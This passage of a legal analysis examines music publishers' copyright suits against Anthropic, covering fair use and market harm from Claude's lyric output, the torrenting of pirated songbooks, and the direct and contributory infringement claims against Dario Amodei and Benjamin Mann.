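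The group doesn't have to tie all its losses to Claude, because courts also ask what would happen if many companies did what Anthropic did. In theory Anthropic bears the burden of proving fair use, including on this factor. But because the group has asked to win without a trial, it must show that the important facts aren't in dispute. Anthropic says the group hasn't shown "undisputed market harm". Judge Lee could agree and still deny Anthropic's own motion, leaving the question for a trial.

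Alsup and Chhabria both gave reasons for accepting or rejecting each kind of harm. So did the US Copyright Office, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but courts don't have to follow its views.

| Question | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes, highly | Yes, highly | Often, but it depends on the model and its use |
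| Does substitution by copied text count? | Yes, but the authors alleged none | Yes, but the models gave only tiny snippets | Yes |
| Do lost training fees count? | No | No | Yes, where licensing is available or likely |
| Does dilution count? | No | Yes, but the authors lacked evidence | Yes |

The disagreement is widest over dilution. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes the *Kadrey* ruling as a roadmap for other authors, and the music publishers have followed it.

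### Copied lyrics in place of licensed ones

Substitution is the most conventional kind of market harm. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs license lyrics to LyricFind, Musixmatch, Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube. LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense them to search engines such as Google. People use these services to look up a song, identify one from a half-remembered line, or find a translation, and Claude has done all three without a license. The plaintiffs say their income from remixes, sheet music, karaoke and greeting cards is also at risk, because Claude can mix existing lyrics with other text.

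Even in rulings that favored AI companies, judges treated the harm from models reproducing copyrighted work as serious. Alsup wrote that if infringing copies had reached the public through Claude's output, "this would be a different case". Chhabria thought harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books it was trained on.

The Universal group says it has that evidence. By its account, Claude gave investigators verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs when they asked for them directly. The investigators also obtained lyrics through dozens of requests that didn't ask for an existing song's words. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor the group hired as an expert, compared the answers with the originals and confirmed the overlap.

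Anthropic responds that the group's own agents prompted many of these answers and that it has since strengthened Claude's guardrails. It also argues, as a separate defense, that users, not Anthropic, make any copies in the output. An investigator's test isn't a lost sale, because the investigator wouldn't otherwise have visited a lyric site. But the tests do show what Claude could do for ordinary users, which is relevant when a court asks what would happen if the practice became widespread.

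This harm may not count against all of the copying. Judge Lee might treat training and output as separate uses, much as Alsup separated training from Anthropic's permanent library. Anthropic could then lose on the lyrics Claude returned but win on the training. The group wants her to consider the two together, on the view that the purpose of the training was to produce output.

Sony and Warner support this theory with answers from Claude that contain the lyrics to six songs. They would need more examples to show harm across tens of thousands of songs, unless the court accepts a sample.

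### Fees for training licenses

The Universal group says a market for training licenses already exists. Copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and the group has licensed songs for training to several companies, including the AI music companies Udio and Klay Vision. On this view, Anthropic harmed the group by taking for free what other companies pay to license.

Anthropic says the group isn't entitled to a market for training licenses. The underlying objection is that counting lost license fees as harm is circular, because a copyright owner could claim a lost fee for any unlicensed use but has no right to one if the use is fair. Courts therefore count lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and they are reluctant to count them for transformative uses. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm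 because of this circularity.

The Recording Industry Association of America and other music groups address the objection in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing by outsiders to the case who want to influence the result. They argue that actual licensing deals remove the circularity, because the court no longer has to imagine a market, and that having to buy licenses wouldn't stop AI development. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild joined a similar brief, arguing that unlicensed training interferes with owners who are signing such deals, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

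The deals are useful evidence but don't settle the point. Some AI companies may have paid to avoid a lawsuit rather than because they thought the law required a license. Udio and Klay sell products that make music, so their licenses aren't closely comparable to a license for training a chatbot, where lyrics are a tiny part of the text. A license from a music publisher to another developer of general language models would be much better evidence. Sony and Warner say they have licensed songs to several AI companies, so Anthropic will probably want to know which companies and what they do with the songs.

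Judge Lee already considered this theory in March 2025, when she refused to order Anthropic to stop using the group's lyrics for training while the case continued. She wrote that the group's declarations lacked "details or specifics" about how Anthropic's conduct had affected the group's talks with other AI developers (quoted in TorrentFreak, *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*). She also wrote that an injunction must be "grounded in evidence" and not in harm the owners "might suffer" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*).

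That ruling concerned an emergency order, which required the group to show harm that money couldn't repair. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) adds that the judge also found the proposed order too broad. She didn't decide fair use, where the group needs less proof of harm, and the group has had another year to gather evidence. Still, she wanted specifics then and asked for them again this October.

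### New lyrics that crowd out human ones

Dilution is the newest theory, and it is potentially the most damaging to Anthropic because guardrails do not prevent it. It applies even if Claude never repeats a line from an existing song.

Chhabria explained the market dilution theory in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. He reasoned that generative AI can flood a market with songs, books and images that take a fraction of the usual time and creativity to make, and that training it on human work can therefore weaken people's incentive to create, which copyright exists to protect. He expected that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had no real evidence for it.

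The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, records that Alsup refused to count "an explosion of competing works" as harm. The Office had already taken the view that Chhabria later took, writing in its May 2025 report that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for works of the same kind. It acknowledged that this was new legal ground. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expected later cases and appeals to reconcile the two judges' opinions, but no appeal from either has yet done so.

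The Universal group's best example is music streaming. Services such as Spotify put money into a pool and divide it by share of streams. Suppose the pool is $100 million and songs with AI-written lyrics come to account for 2 percent of streams. Human-written songs then earn $98 million, even if listeners play them as often as before. The group also quotes interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude, in which creative professionals worried about AI music saturating streaming platforms.

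Anthropic argues that fair use is concerned with "the problem of substitution, not competition". It says Claude's new lyrics cause no harm that copyright recognizes if they don't replace any particular song. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports that position in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

Anthropic also disputes the facts, citing a statement by the lead plaintiff's parent company. In March 2026, the month the Universal group filed its motion, Universal Music Group told investors it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The statement is awkward for Universal but doesn't defeat its argument, because it concerns current revenue and the fourth factor also covers likely future harm. It doesn't apply to Sony or Warner, though Anthropic's lawyers will very likely search their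 investor calls for similar statements.

The evidence connecting Claude to any dilution looks weak so far. At the October 21 hearing, Matt Oppenheim, the group's lawyer, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, as EconoTimes reported, citing Reuters. That is roughly 650 a day. But a songwriter loses no income from a request for a birthday song unless the user would otherwise have paid for one, and Claude's lyrics reach a streaming service only if somebody sets them to music and uploads the song. Judge Lee asked the group to explain how Claude's lyric writing threatens demand for its songs. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the group had found no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

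The group also has to show that the copying caused the harm. Claude might write lyrics about as well even if Anthropic had left these 499 songs out of its training data. The group will probably reply that the court should consider the effect of widespread copying, and so should compare Claude with a model trained on no unlicensed lyrics. That comparison is better for the group but hard to test, because it would require training another large model.

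Sony and Warner allege crowding out in their complaint, and their much larger catalogs might make the comparison easier, because tens of thousands of songs are more likely than 499 to affect how well a model writes lyrics. The publishers would still need evidence about Claude rather than about AI music in general.

### What appeals courts have said

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against the AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

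ROSS was a startup that built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in judges' opinions. ROSS trained its tool on questions that contractors had written from those headnotes. According to the Third Circuit, the district court found that the questions copied 2,243 headnotes and that fair use didn't excuse the copying. The Third Circuit agreed.

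Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the decision is bad news for other AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance, by contrast, calls the decision a disservice to fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

The ROSS case differs from the Anthropic suits in ways that help each side. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026) explained in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's tool didn't generate text, learned from dry legal summaries, and competed directly with Westlaw. The Universal group can argue that its case is stronger because lyrics are far more creative than headnotes and Claude has shown the copied text to users. Anthropic can argue that ROSS copied Westlaw to replace it, whereas almost nobody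 subscribes to Claude instead of using a lyric site.

Another Third Circuit ruling shows that copying a whole work word for word doesn't always defeat a fair use defense. On April 7, 2026, the court found that such a defense would probably succeed for UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards after governments had written them into building codes. The site was telling people what the law is, and the standards' owner hadn't proved that it lost its market. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that ROSS relied on this decision, but Thomson Reuters seemed better placed to prove harm.

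Neither ruling binds judges in California. Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled on fair use for AI training when the Third Circuit did. Anthropic sought such a ruling on July 14, 2025, when it asked for permission to appeal *Bartz* to the Ninth Circuit early, according to The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split*, but the settlement came first.

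### The October hearings

Judge Lee seemed receptive to Anthropic's defense at a daylong hearing on October 21. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she said "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

The remark about mash-ups is a problem for the Universal group, which had compared mash-up lyrics to unlicensed remixes. It could also affect Sony and Warner, because Count III covers derivatives of existing lyrics as well as exact copies. But a mash-up can be a parody or two choruses pasted together, and the two raise different fair use questions.

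The judge was less patient at the second hearing, on October 30. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in the case, Law360 reported.

The Universal group's motion suggests what those categories might be: lyrics Claude gave when asked directly, lyrics that appeared in response to other prompts, and new lyrics Claude wrote. Exact copies are evidence of substitution, while new lyrics matter mainly for dilution. A judge can't decide what harm training causes until she knows how much of each kind Claude produces and which kinds the parties want her to consider.

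Anthropic has a reason to discuss output in general terms, because most of what Claude writes has nothing to do with songs. The group has a reason to focus on lyrics. The judge's frustration with Anthropic may mean only that she wants to rule on each category separately, which would fit her comment about slicing the case. Both sides' motions were still pending at the October 30 hearing.

A split ruling seems at least as likely as an outright win. She could find that training on lyrics is fair use but reproducing them isn't, or decide some factors now and leave market harm to a jury. Her questions so far suggest that she doubts the group's evidence of dilution more than its evidence of copied lyrics.

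### Scraped websites and scanned books

Sony and Warner accuse Anthropic of getting lyrics in several ways, and how it got them can change the fair use analysis. This matters more when judging whether Anthropic could obtain and keep the copies than whether it could train on them.

Books that Anthropic bought and scanned are the easiest for it to defend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Bartz* that the company wanted to build a central library of "all the books in the world" and keep it "forever". For part of that library, it bought printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Judge Alsup held that this was fair use in its own right, because Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced it with a copy that was easier to store and search. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the fourth factor was neutral because changing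 the format without sharing the file didn't take anything the authors were entitled to.

The same reasoning should cover a second-hand songbook. Sony and Warner object that Anthropic destroyed the books, but in *Bartz* the destruction helped the company because the scan replaced the paper copy instead of adding to it. Their better argument is that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't accuse Claude of repeating their books, whereas if Claude can recite a song it learned from a scanned page, the copy no longer stays inside Anthropic.

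Lyrics from websites are harder to classify. Anybody can read them for free, so scraping them doesn't look like stealing a book. But Anthropic didn't buy them, so it can't argue that it merely changed the format of a copy it owned. The publishers also say it broke the sites' terms of use. That might give Musixmatch or LyricFind a contract claim, but it doesn't automatically defeat fair use. The Supreme Court has expressed doubt about how much a copier's bad faith should matter.

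A more promising argument for the publishers is that Anthropic could have paid for the same text. LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense lyrics to other businesses, including search engines. When Alsup rejected Anthropic's defense for its pirated library, he objected to taking a work "you could otherwise buy". Anthropic can reply that a search engine's license covers showing lyrics to people, which Anthropic wasn't seeking permission to do.

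Anthropic's fair use defense is weakest for lyrics from pirated songbooks, though *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ on how much piracy matters. Under either ruling, the source would not decide whether training on lyrics from websites or purchased books was fair. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup treated each use separately and found the training copies fair, even though he condemned how Anthropic had obtained some of the books.

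Anthropic may also have copied the same song from a website, a dataset and a scanned songbook. Courts award statutory damages for each work rather than each copy, so Anthropic needs a good defense for every copy of a song to avoid paying damages for it.

### What a ruling would bind

A summary judgment ruling from Judge Lee would decide the issue for the 499 songs in *Concord I*, but it wouldn't be binding precedent for another district judge, or even for her in a later case. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) makes the same point about *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The judges in those two cases disagreed over dilution, which shows how little one district judge has to defer to another. The Authors Guild stressed that *Kadrey* affected only its thirteen plaintiffs because it wasn't a class action.

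If Anthropic wins against the Universal group, the ruling won't bind Sony and Warner, but if Judge Lee also hears their case, they would need to explain how it differs. Their lyrics are just as creative as the Universal group's, and Anthropic allegedly copied them just as completely, so the second and third fair use factors would probably come out the same way. On the fourth factor, they could offer new evidence, such as better licensing deals, lost customers or findings about recent Claude models. A different judge could accept their arguments without new evidence.

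If Anthropic loses the earlier case, Sony and Warner could hold it to that ruling only if the issue is identical, the earlier court actually decided it, the judgment is final, and the judge in their own case thinks it fair. Courts hesitate to hold a defendant to a loss when other courts have ruled the other way, so Anthropic would point out that Judge Alsup accepted its training defense in *Bartz*. The settlement of that case weakens the point, because the fair use ruling never became part of a final judgment in Anthropic's favor.

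The claims also differ. A finding that Anthropic trained Claude to recite lyrics might carry over, because it concerns what the company did with lyrics in general, but a finding that Claude harmed the market for the Universal group's songs would be harder to reuse. The evidence would overlap more for songs that both groups partly own, such as "California Gurls", but each owner has its own licenses and would have to prove its own losses.

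Only a higher court could settle the question for all these cases. Judge Lee could let the losing side appeal early, as the Delaware judge did in *ROSS*, if she thought a ruling from the Ninth Circuit would speed up the litigation. She would have a good reason to, because several music publishers are suing Anthropic over the same kind of copying. A published Ninth Circuit decision on training with lyrics would bind whichever judge has the Sony and Warner suit, who would still have to apply it to those publishers' songs and market.

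## Pirated songbooks and the claims against Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann

Sony and Warner could win their torrenting claims even if they lose on training. Counts I and II, the only ones that name Amodei and Mann, concern how Anthropic got books of lyrics and sheet music in 2021 and 2022, before it released any version of Claude. Anthropic has already lost an important ruling about the same downloads in *Bartz*. Amodei is in a better position than the company because he has an argument that seems to have worked in *Concord II*.

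### How one download can infringe two rights

A BitTorrent user's program, called a client, requests different pieces of a file from many people at once and offers each piece to others as soon as it arrives. Clients generally upload more to users who send pieces back, so someone who shares nothing tends to get slower downloads. Many clients also keep uploading after the download finishes, until the user stops them. But a user can limit uploads in the settings, and a client sends nothing if nobody requests a piece.

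Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music claim that downloading each songbook was unlawful copying and uploading it was unlawful distribution. They also allege that other users probably shared each torrented work thousands of times.

The uploading claim matters because uploading is harder to excuse than downloading. Anthropic can argue that it wanted the books for AI research, but sharing a Bon Jovi songbook with other people does nothing for that research. Anthropic would have to defend the uploading as an unavoidable side effect of the download.

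### What the evidence establishes

Most of the known facts come from Judge Alsup's rulings in *Bartz*, which the publishers quote at length. Mann's June 2021 download from Library Genesis (LibGen) was so large that he set up a program, which he called "a cute little libgen babysitter", to pause the download if his disk filled up.

In July 2022, Mann sent colleagues a link to Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi, with the message "just in time!" Anthropic's engineers compared the library's seven million files with the five million they already had, then downloaded the roughly two million they were missing.

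Alsup described these events in his June 2025 fair use order and in a July 2025 order that let the authors sue as a class. Anthropic settled before trial, so no jury heard the evidence. Findings from a settled case normally don't bind the defendant in a later one, so Sony and Warner will have to prove the facts themselves. That shouldn't be hard where the evidence is Anthropic's own messages and testimony.

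| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Mann downloaded at least five million books from LibGen | Found in *Bartz* |
| Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from PiLiMi | Found in *Bartz* |
| Mann knew the LibGen books were pirated | Found in *Bartz* |
| Amodei approved the LibGen download | Admitted by Mann in *Concord II* |
| Amodei and Mann directed the PiLiMi download | Alleged |
| The downloads included books containing the Exhibit A songs | Alleged, from the libraries' catalogs |
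| Anthropic uploaded pieces of those books | Alleged; Anthropic disputes a similar claim by authors |
| The books helped train a commercial Claude model | Alleged; Anthropic denies training those models on them |

The publishers' lawyers may already have seen better evidence than the catalogs. On September 8, 2025, a magistrate judge in *Concord I* ordered Anthropic to hand over the text and metadata of both collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers' law firm in that case also represents Sony and Warner, but courts usually forbid lawyers to reuse one case's confidential documents in another. Such a restriction would explain why the new complaint relies on catalogs it describes as non-confidential. Sony and Warner can request the files in their own case. If they get them, matching songs to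 books should be tedious but not difficult.

They will need the files because a book's presence in a pirate library doesn't prove that Anthropic downloaded it. In August 2025, the Universal group said that LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). That figure covers the whole library, while Anthropic's own copy would show which of those works it took.

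### Why Alsup did not excuse the pirated library

Fortune (2025) reported that Alsup called Anthropic's training "quintessentially transformative". Anthropic argued that fair use also covered the pirated books because it had downloaded them as a step toward training. Alsup disagreed because Anthropic had also kept the books in a permanent library for whatever purposes its staff might later think of.

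Keeping that library was an ordinary use of books. People normally buy books they want to keep for reference, so each pirated copy replaced a purchase. Amodei had acknowledged that Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but he wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic also kept the files after legal concerns had made it, in words from the *Bartz* record, "not so gung ho about" training on them. It would have had little reason to keep them if it had downloaded them only for training.

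Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training right away and then deleted it. His ruling was narrower. He denied Anthropic summary judgment on the library copies, and the claims over them moved toward trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). The case settled before any verdict on liability.

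In *Kadrey*, by contrast, Judge Chhabria thought a court should judge Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for, which makes piracy much easier to defend. He left room for an argument that using pirate libraries helps to keep them going, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. Sony and Warner allege this about Anthropic. They would need to show that one more downloader made a difference to sites that already had a great many users.

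Anthropic denies that it trained commercial Claude models on the torrented books. The denial helps the company answer the charge that it built its products on stolen songbooks, but it makes Chhabria's approach harder for Anthropic to use. If the books had little to do with training, Anthropic can't easily excuse the download by arguing that training is fair use.

Anthropic could instead point to its research models, since the publishers allege that it trained at least one of them on text from the two libraries. It might argue that research is also a transformative purpose, but it would still have to explain why it kept millions of books indefinitely.

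### Whether Anthropic uploaded anything

Anthropic has challenged the uploading theory in separate lawsuits, brought by some authors and book publishers who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement. Those cases are now before Judge P. Casey Pitts. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic asked him to pause the exchange of evidence about uploading until he rules on its motions to dismiss, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026). The hearing on those motions is set for December 17. One of the cases, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, has 102 plaintiffs and covers 875 works.

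Anthropic argues that the plaintiffs haven't identified a work it sent or anyone who received one. It also says any uploading was automatic and therefore wasn't its own act. It says that to investigate, the parties would have to subpoena unknown BitTorrent users and reconstruct network activity from 2021 and 2022. It did not ask Pitts to pause discovery about the downloads.

The argument about missing recipients is the better one. The Ninth Circuit has held that distribution requires an actual transfer, so offering a file isn't enough. Sony and Warner could hire an expert to show that a client downloading millions of books almost certainly uploaded some of them. That would be good evidence of uploading in general, but it wouldn't do much to show that any particular songbook was uploaded, since nobody else might have been downloading it that day. Server logs or saved client settings could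 help, if they still exist after five years.

The argument about automatic uploads is less convincing. Courts protect companies whose machines respond automatically to other people's commands, such as an internet provider passing along a customer's data, but Mann wasn't running a service for others. He chose to use BitTorrent for Anthropic's benefit, and uploading is a normal part of how BitTorrent works.

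Defeating the uploading claim entirely would remove only half of Count I. The publishers could still argue that each download was an unlawful copy, and statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of rights infringed in each work. This may be why Anthropic did not challenge the torrenting claim in its August motion in *Concord II*.

### Whether the *Bartz* settlement covers any songbooks

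Anthropic may look for songbooks it has already paid for in the *Bartz* settlement, because a settlement usually ends the claims of everyone it covers. That settlement applies to an agreed list of about 482,000 books, each with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a copyright registered in time. Most of the more than seven million files Anthropic downloaded fall outside the list, although many of those are duplicates or unregistered editions.

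Songbooks have ISBNs, and some may be on the list. Many of the books named in the complaint came from companies that print sheet music under license. Such a company may own the copyright in the book, while Sony or Warner owns the songs. If the company took part in the settlement, Anthropic could argue that it resolved all claims over the book, including those over the songs. Sony and Warner would answer that a licensee can't give up claims it doesn't own.

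Sony or Warner might also have been a class member itself, if it owned the right to copy a listed book. Its claim over that book would then depend on whether it opted out. But a release for one book would be of limited use if the same song also appeared in an unlisted one. The publishers also allege that Anthropic downloaded standalone sheet music, which often has no ISBN.

News coverage up to early December does not report Anthropic making this argument against any music publisher. The appeals over the settlement may also have kept the release from taking effect.

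### The three-year deadline

A copyright owner must sue within three years of the date on which the claim "accrued". If a claim accrues on the date of the copying, Sony and Warner were too late when they sued on August 28, 2026. Their time would have run out in June 2024 for the LibGen books and in July 2025 for the PiLiMi books.

The Ninth Circuit uses a more generous test, the discovery rule. The three years start when the owner learns of the infringement or reasonably should have. To win under that rule, Anthropic would have to show that the publishers should have discovered the downloads before August 28, 2023.

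That looks difficult. In August 2023, the *Bartz* lawsuit was still a year away. Universal's group didn't mention LibGen when it filed *Concord I* that October, and it later told Judge Lee that it had learned of the torrenting only from Alsup's July 2025 order. Anthropic could argue that the music industry should have been suspicious because of reports in 2023 that other AI developers had trained on pirated books. But being suspicious of AI companies in general is very different from knowing that Anthropic had downloaded LibGen.

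The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* also helps Warner Chappell seek damages for downloads from 2021. Sherman Nealy, a music producer, had sued over uses of his songs going back ten years. Warner Chappell argued that even if the discovery rule made his claims timely, he could recover money only for the three years before he sued. The Court ruled against Warner Chappell, holding that a timely claim has no separate time limit on damages.

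The Court assumed without deciding that the discovery rule was valid. Three justices dissented and wrote that the Copyright Act almost certainly doesn't allow it outside cases such as fraud. If a majority agrees, most of the torrenting claims in this case will probably fail, and the publishers will need evidence of copying after August 2023. Making a new copy of an old file starts a new limitations period, but keeping the file doesn't, because possession isn't one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

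News coverage doesn't report Anthropic using the deadline against the music publishers' torrenting claims either. This means little, because a defendant normally raises both a release and a missed deadline in its answer, and Anthropic has moved to dismiss parts of *Concord II* first. In *Concord I*, which doesn't include torrenting, Anthropic answered the complaint in October 2025 with 20 defenses, including fair use, innocent infringement and copyright misuse, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic raises 20 affirmative defenses* (2025). Innocent infringement would be a hard defense to make for the LibGen books, because Alsup found that Mann knew they were pirated.

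### Is approving a download the same as making one?

In Count I, the publishers accuse Amodei of direct infringement, meaning that he himself violated their rights. The Universal group made the same accusation in *Concord II*, and on August 3, 2026, Amodei's personal lawyers asked Judge Lee to dismiss it.

They argued that a direct infringer has to do the copying. By their count, the Universal group's complaint has nearly 200 paragraphs about copying by other people but "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", as Music Business Worldwide quotes the motion. They said approving someone else's download could at most be contributory infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Dario Amodei seeks dismissal of direct infringement claim* (2026) describes the argument similarly. The motion did not challenge the group's separate contributory infringement claim.

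The publishers allege that Amodei authorized the copying, and the Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" copying. But the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* in 1994 that Congress added "authorize" to confirm that contributory liability exists. On that reading, a person who only authorizes copying isn't a direct infringer.

The Universal group responded on August 31 that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorizes or directs the copying, according to PayAuthors. This argument also has support, since the Ninth Circuit has long held company officers personally responsible for wrongs they authorize or direct, including in intellectual property cases. It would be odd to hold an employee liable for obeying an order but not the boss who gave it.

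That rule prevents an officer from using the company to avoid personal liability, but it doesn't settle which kind of infringement the officer committed. Amodei's lawyers can accept that he might be personally liable and still argue that the group chose the wrong claim. His position seems slightly stronger, mainly because the contributory claim already covers a boss who orders others to infringe.

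The choice between a direct and a contributory infringement claim could decide whether he has to pay. A direct infringer is liable even if he believed the copying was legal, but contributory infringement requires a guilty state of mind, and the Supreme Court made that requirement stricter in 2026.

### What Mann has admitted

Mann did not join Amodei's motion, which would have helped him less because Alsup had found that Mann himself downloaded the LibGen books. After a dispute over timing, Judge Lee gave Mann two more weeks and ordered him to answer the *Concord II* complaint by August 17, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee orders Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann to answer Concord Music II complaint* (2026).

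In his answer, Mann admitted that he had discussed acquiring the LibGen data with Amodei and other colleagues and that "Dr. Amodei approved". Sony and Warner included the admission in their complaint less than two weeks after the deadline. They cite it alongside an Anthropic policy that they say required Amodei's express approval before anyone obtained a new dataset for developing models.

The admission is good evidence against Mann, and probably against Anthropic, since it concerns his work there. It may not be admissible against Amodei, who didn't make the statement, but the publishers could seek admissible evidence by questioning both men under oath. The admission doesn't undermine Amodei's motion, because his lawyers argued that approval isn't copying and so never needed to deny the approval.

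The publishers also cite older evidence about what Mann knew. He had called LibGen "sketchy AF" in internal discussions and had downloaded part of it at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. He testified that he had discussed the legality of torrenting LibGen with Anthropic's attorneys but wouldn't say whether it was lawful.

For the PiLiMi books, Mann can use one of Amodei's arguments. The publishers allege that other employees downloaded them at Mann's direction, which makes him look more like a contributory infringer than a direct one. Count I doesn't distinguish between the two downloads, so a judge could keep the direct claim against him for LibGen and dismiss it for PiLiMi.

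### What the November ruling means for Amodei

The November 4 dismissal that Law360 reported must cover the direct torrenting claim against Amodei, because that was the only claim he had challenged. The Universal group can bring the claim again if it has facts showing that he took part in the copying himself, for example by running a download or moving the files.

Sony and Warner have the same problem with their direct infringement claim against Amodei, even though they filed their complaint 25 days after his motion. They allege that the LibGen download happened with his "knowledge, approval, and participation," but the details they provide are about consultation and approval. They also allege that he worked closely on Anthropic's models, which isn't the same as copying a songbook. If the same judge hears their case, they'll probably have to find better facts or rely on Count II against him.

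### Contributory infringement after *Cox*

In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record labels and music publishers, including companies in the Sony and Warner groups, had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating songs, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion.

The Supreme Court sided with Cox. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, so knowing that other people are infringing isn't enough. A service provider has that intent if it induces customers to infringe or offers a service tailored to infringement. Cox did neither, and sold ordinary internet access, which people use mostly for legal things.

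By April 7, the Universal group of music publishers had responded by rewriting its complaint in *Concord II*. The new version moved the contributory claim from Anthropic to Amodei and Mann and added their testimony from the newly unsealed *Bartz* filings. On April 20, the group permanently dropped its contributory and vicarious claims from *Concord I* in Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). Under the new test, the contributory claim was stronger against two people who had discussed a specific download than against a company whose users might misuse a chatbot.

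Contributory infringement claims against AI companies can still proceed after *Cox*. In a case about pirated books, a district court let authors pursue such a claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA, partly on the theory that the company had offered a service tailored to infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026).

### How Count II fares under the new test

Amodei and Mann weren't selling a service to strangers, so the question about tailored services hardly applies to them, and Count II depends on inducement. The publishers seem to have written that count with *Cox* in mind, since they allege that the founders "expressly directed, approved, controlled, and intentionally induced" the torrenting.

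The claim against Amodei over LibGen looks strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Copying was the purpose of what Amodei allegedly approved, whereas Cox was indifferent to what its customers copied. If the policy worked as the publishers describe, Mann couldn't have gone ahead without his approval. The publishers also allege that Amodei knew LibGen was an illegal site and that Anthropic's Archive Team had described it as a "blatant violation of copyright".

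Amodei could reply that approving a plan isn't the same as inducing it. The publishers say Mann had downloaded from LibGen before and went to Amodei for permission, so the idea may have been Mann's. A jury might see little difference between permission and encouragement when they come from the chief executive. But *Cox* gives Amodei's lawyers a reason to insist on the distinction, and the publishers will want evidence that he encouraged the download as well as allowing it.

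Both founders could also argue that they didn't intend to infringe because they thought the copying was fair use. Alsup later agreed with Anthropic that training was fair use, so the belief wasn't absurd, at least for books Anthropic meant to train on. But if they support this argument by describing what Anthropic's lawyers told them, they may have to disclose the rest of that advice. They would also have to explain the internal messages calling these libraries illegal.

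The claim about PiLiMi is weaker. The publishers cite the link and the "just in time!" message against Mann, and both look like encouragement. They also allege that Amodei directed and approved the download, but they quote no message or testimony in which he approves it. The dataset policy might be evidence of his approval if it still applied in 2022 and employees followed it.

This difference could affect how many songs Amodei is liable for. Anthropic's engineers took from PiLiMi only the books they hadn't already found in LibGen, so the two downloads should contain mostly different songbooks. For any song that appears only in the PiLiMi books, the publishers would have to rely on their weaker evidence against him.

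## Who is responsible when Claude reproduces lyrics

Amodei's main defense against the torrenting claim is that other people did the copying. Anthropic similarly argues that when Claude's answers contain lyrics, the user who asked for them makes the copy, not the company. If a court agrees, Sony and Warner will lose the part of Count III about output, because they haven't accused Anthropic of helping its users infringe.

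Judge Eumi Lee will decide this question. She has taken the Sony and Warner suit as a related case and now has all seven music copyright suits against Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic II*.

### How a model memorizes a song

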